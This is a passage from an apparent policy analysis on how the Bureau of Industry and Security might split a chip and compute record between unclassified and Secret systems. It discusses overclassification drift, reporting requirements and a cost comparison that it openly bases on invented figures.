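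These methods make the totals less useful. A national figure does not show whether the Midwest depends too much on one company, so the government would have to report that to Congress in confidence. If one company owned most of the country's capacity, even the national total would fail the test.

### Drift towards the highest grade

Officials may not follow a careful table of grades in everyday use, because they readily overclassify and copy old markings. The EU's experience suggests that ordinary confidentiality can spread too. Officials there ended up protecting every fact about an individual site, including some that its neighbours probably wouldn't consider business secrets.

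BIS could make this drift harder by storing the fields separately. If the first five fields in Larkmoor's entry were in an unclassified database and the last two on a Secret network, an analyst who used the unclassified database to write about late filings would have no Secret marking to copy. This would work only if most analysts used that database. If they worked entirely on the Secret network because everything was there, their memos would tend to stay there too.

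BIS could also require officials to give a written reason and an end date whenever they raise a field above its normal grade, and it could publish a yearly count of these decisions. Outsiders could not judge each decision, but they would notice if the count jumped from 10 to 400. Congress could go further and name the fields that Commerce must publish. A President might still claim the power to classify them, but would have to do so openly.

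The Corps loosened its restrictions on the dam inventory about twenty years after imposing them. Most of the chips in a compute record would be scrap by then, so it is risky to restrict the record too much at first and rely on correcting that later.

### The cost of two systems

A divided record costs more than an unclassified one because BIS would have to run two systems and keep them consistent. Whether it costs more than a fully classified record depends mainly on how many people use it. No official estimate seems to exist, so the figures here are invented. Suppose access for each reader costs $2,000 a year on an ordinary system and $20,000 on a Secret one, including the clearance. Suppose also that 30 readers need the Secret fields, and that keeping the two systems consistent and checking what moves between them costs $1 million a year.

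| Number of readers | All unclassified | Divided | All Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $0.08 million | $1.7 million | $0.8 million |
| 200 | $0.4 million | $2.0 million | $4.0 million |

On these figures, dividing the record becomes cheaper than classifying all of it once it has about 90 readers. A record of exported chips could easily have that many, counting export inspectors, licensing officers, auditors and congressional aides. A file on the defences of 15 companies might have fewer, and BIS could reasonably classify all of it.

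Two copies can also disagree. If an inspector corrected Larkmoor's chip count in the unclassified database but the Secret copy kept the old figure, a cleared analyst might report a discrepancy that did not exist. BIS could prevent most of these errors by making every correction in the unclassified database and copying it to the Secret network each night. Moving data up to a classified network is fairly easy, but moving it down is much harder, as Commerce found when it could not get cyberattack warnings out of classified systems. Ordinary users of the record should therefore rarely have to wait for data from the Secret network.
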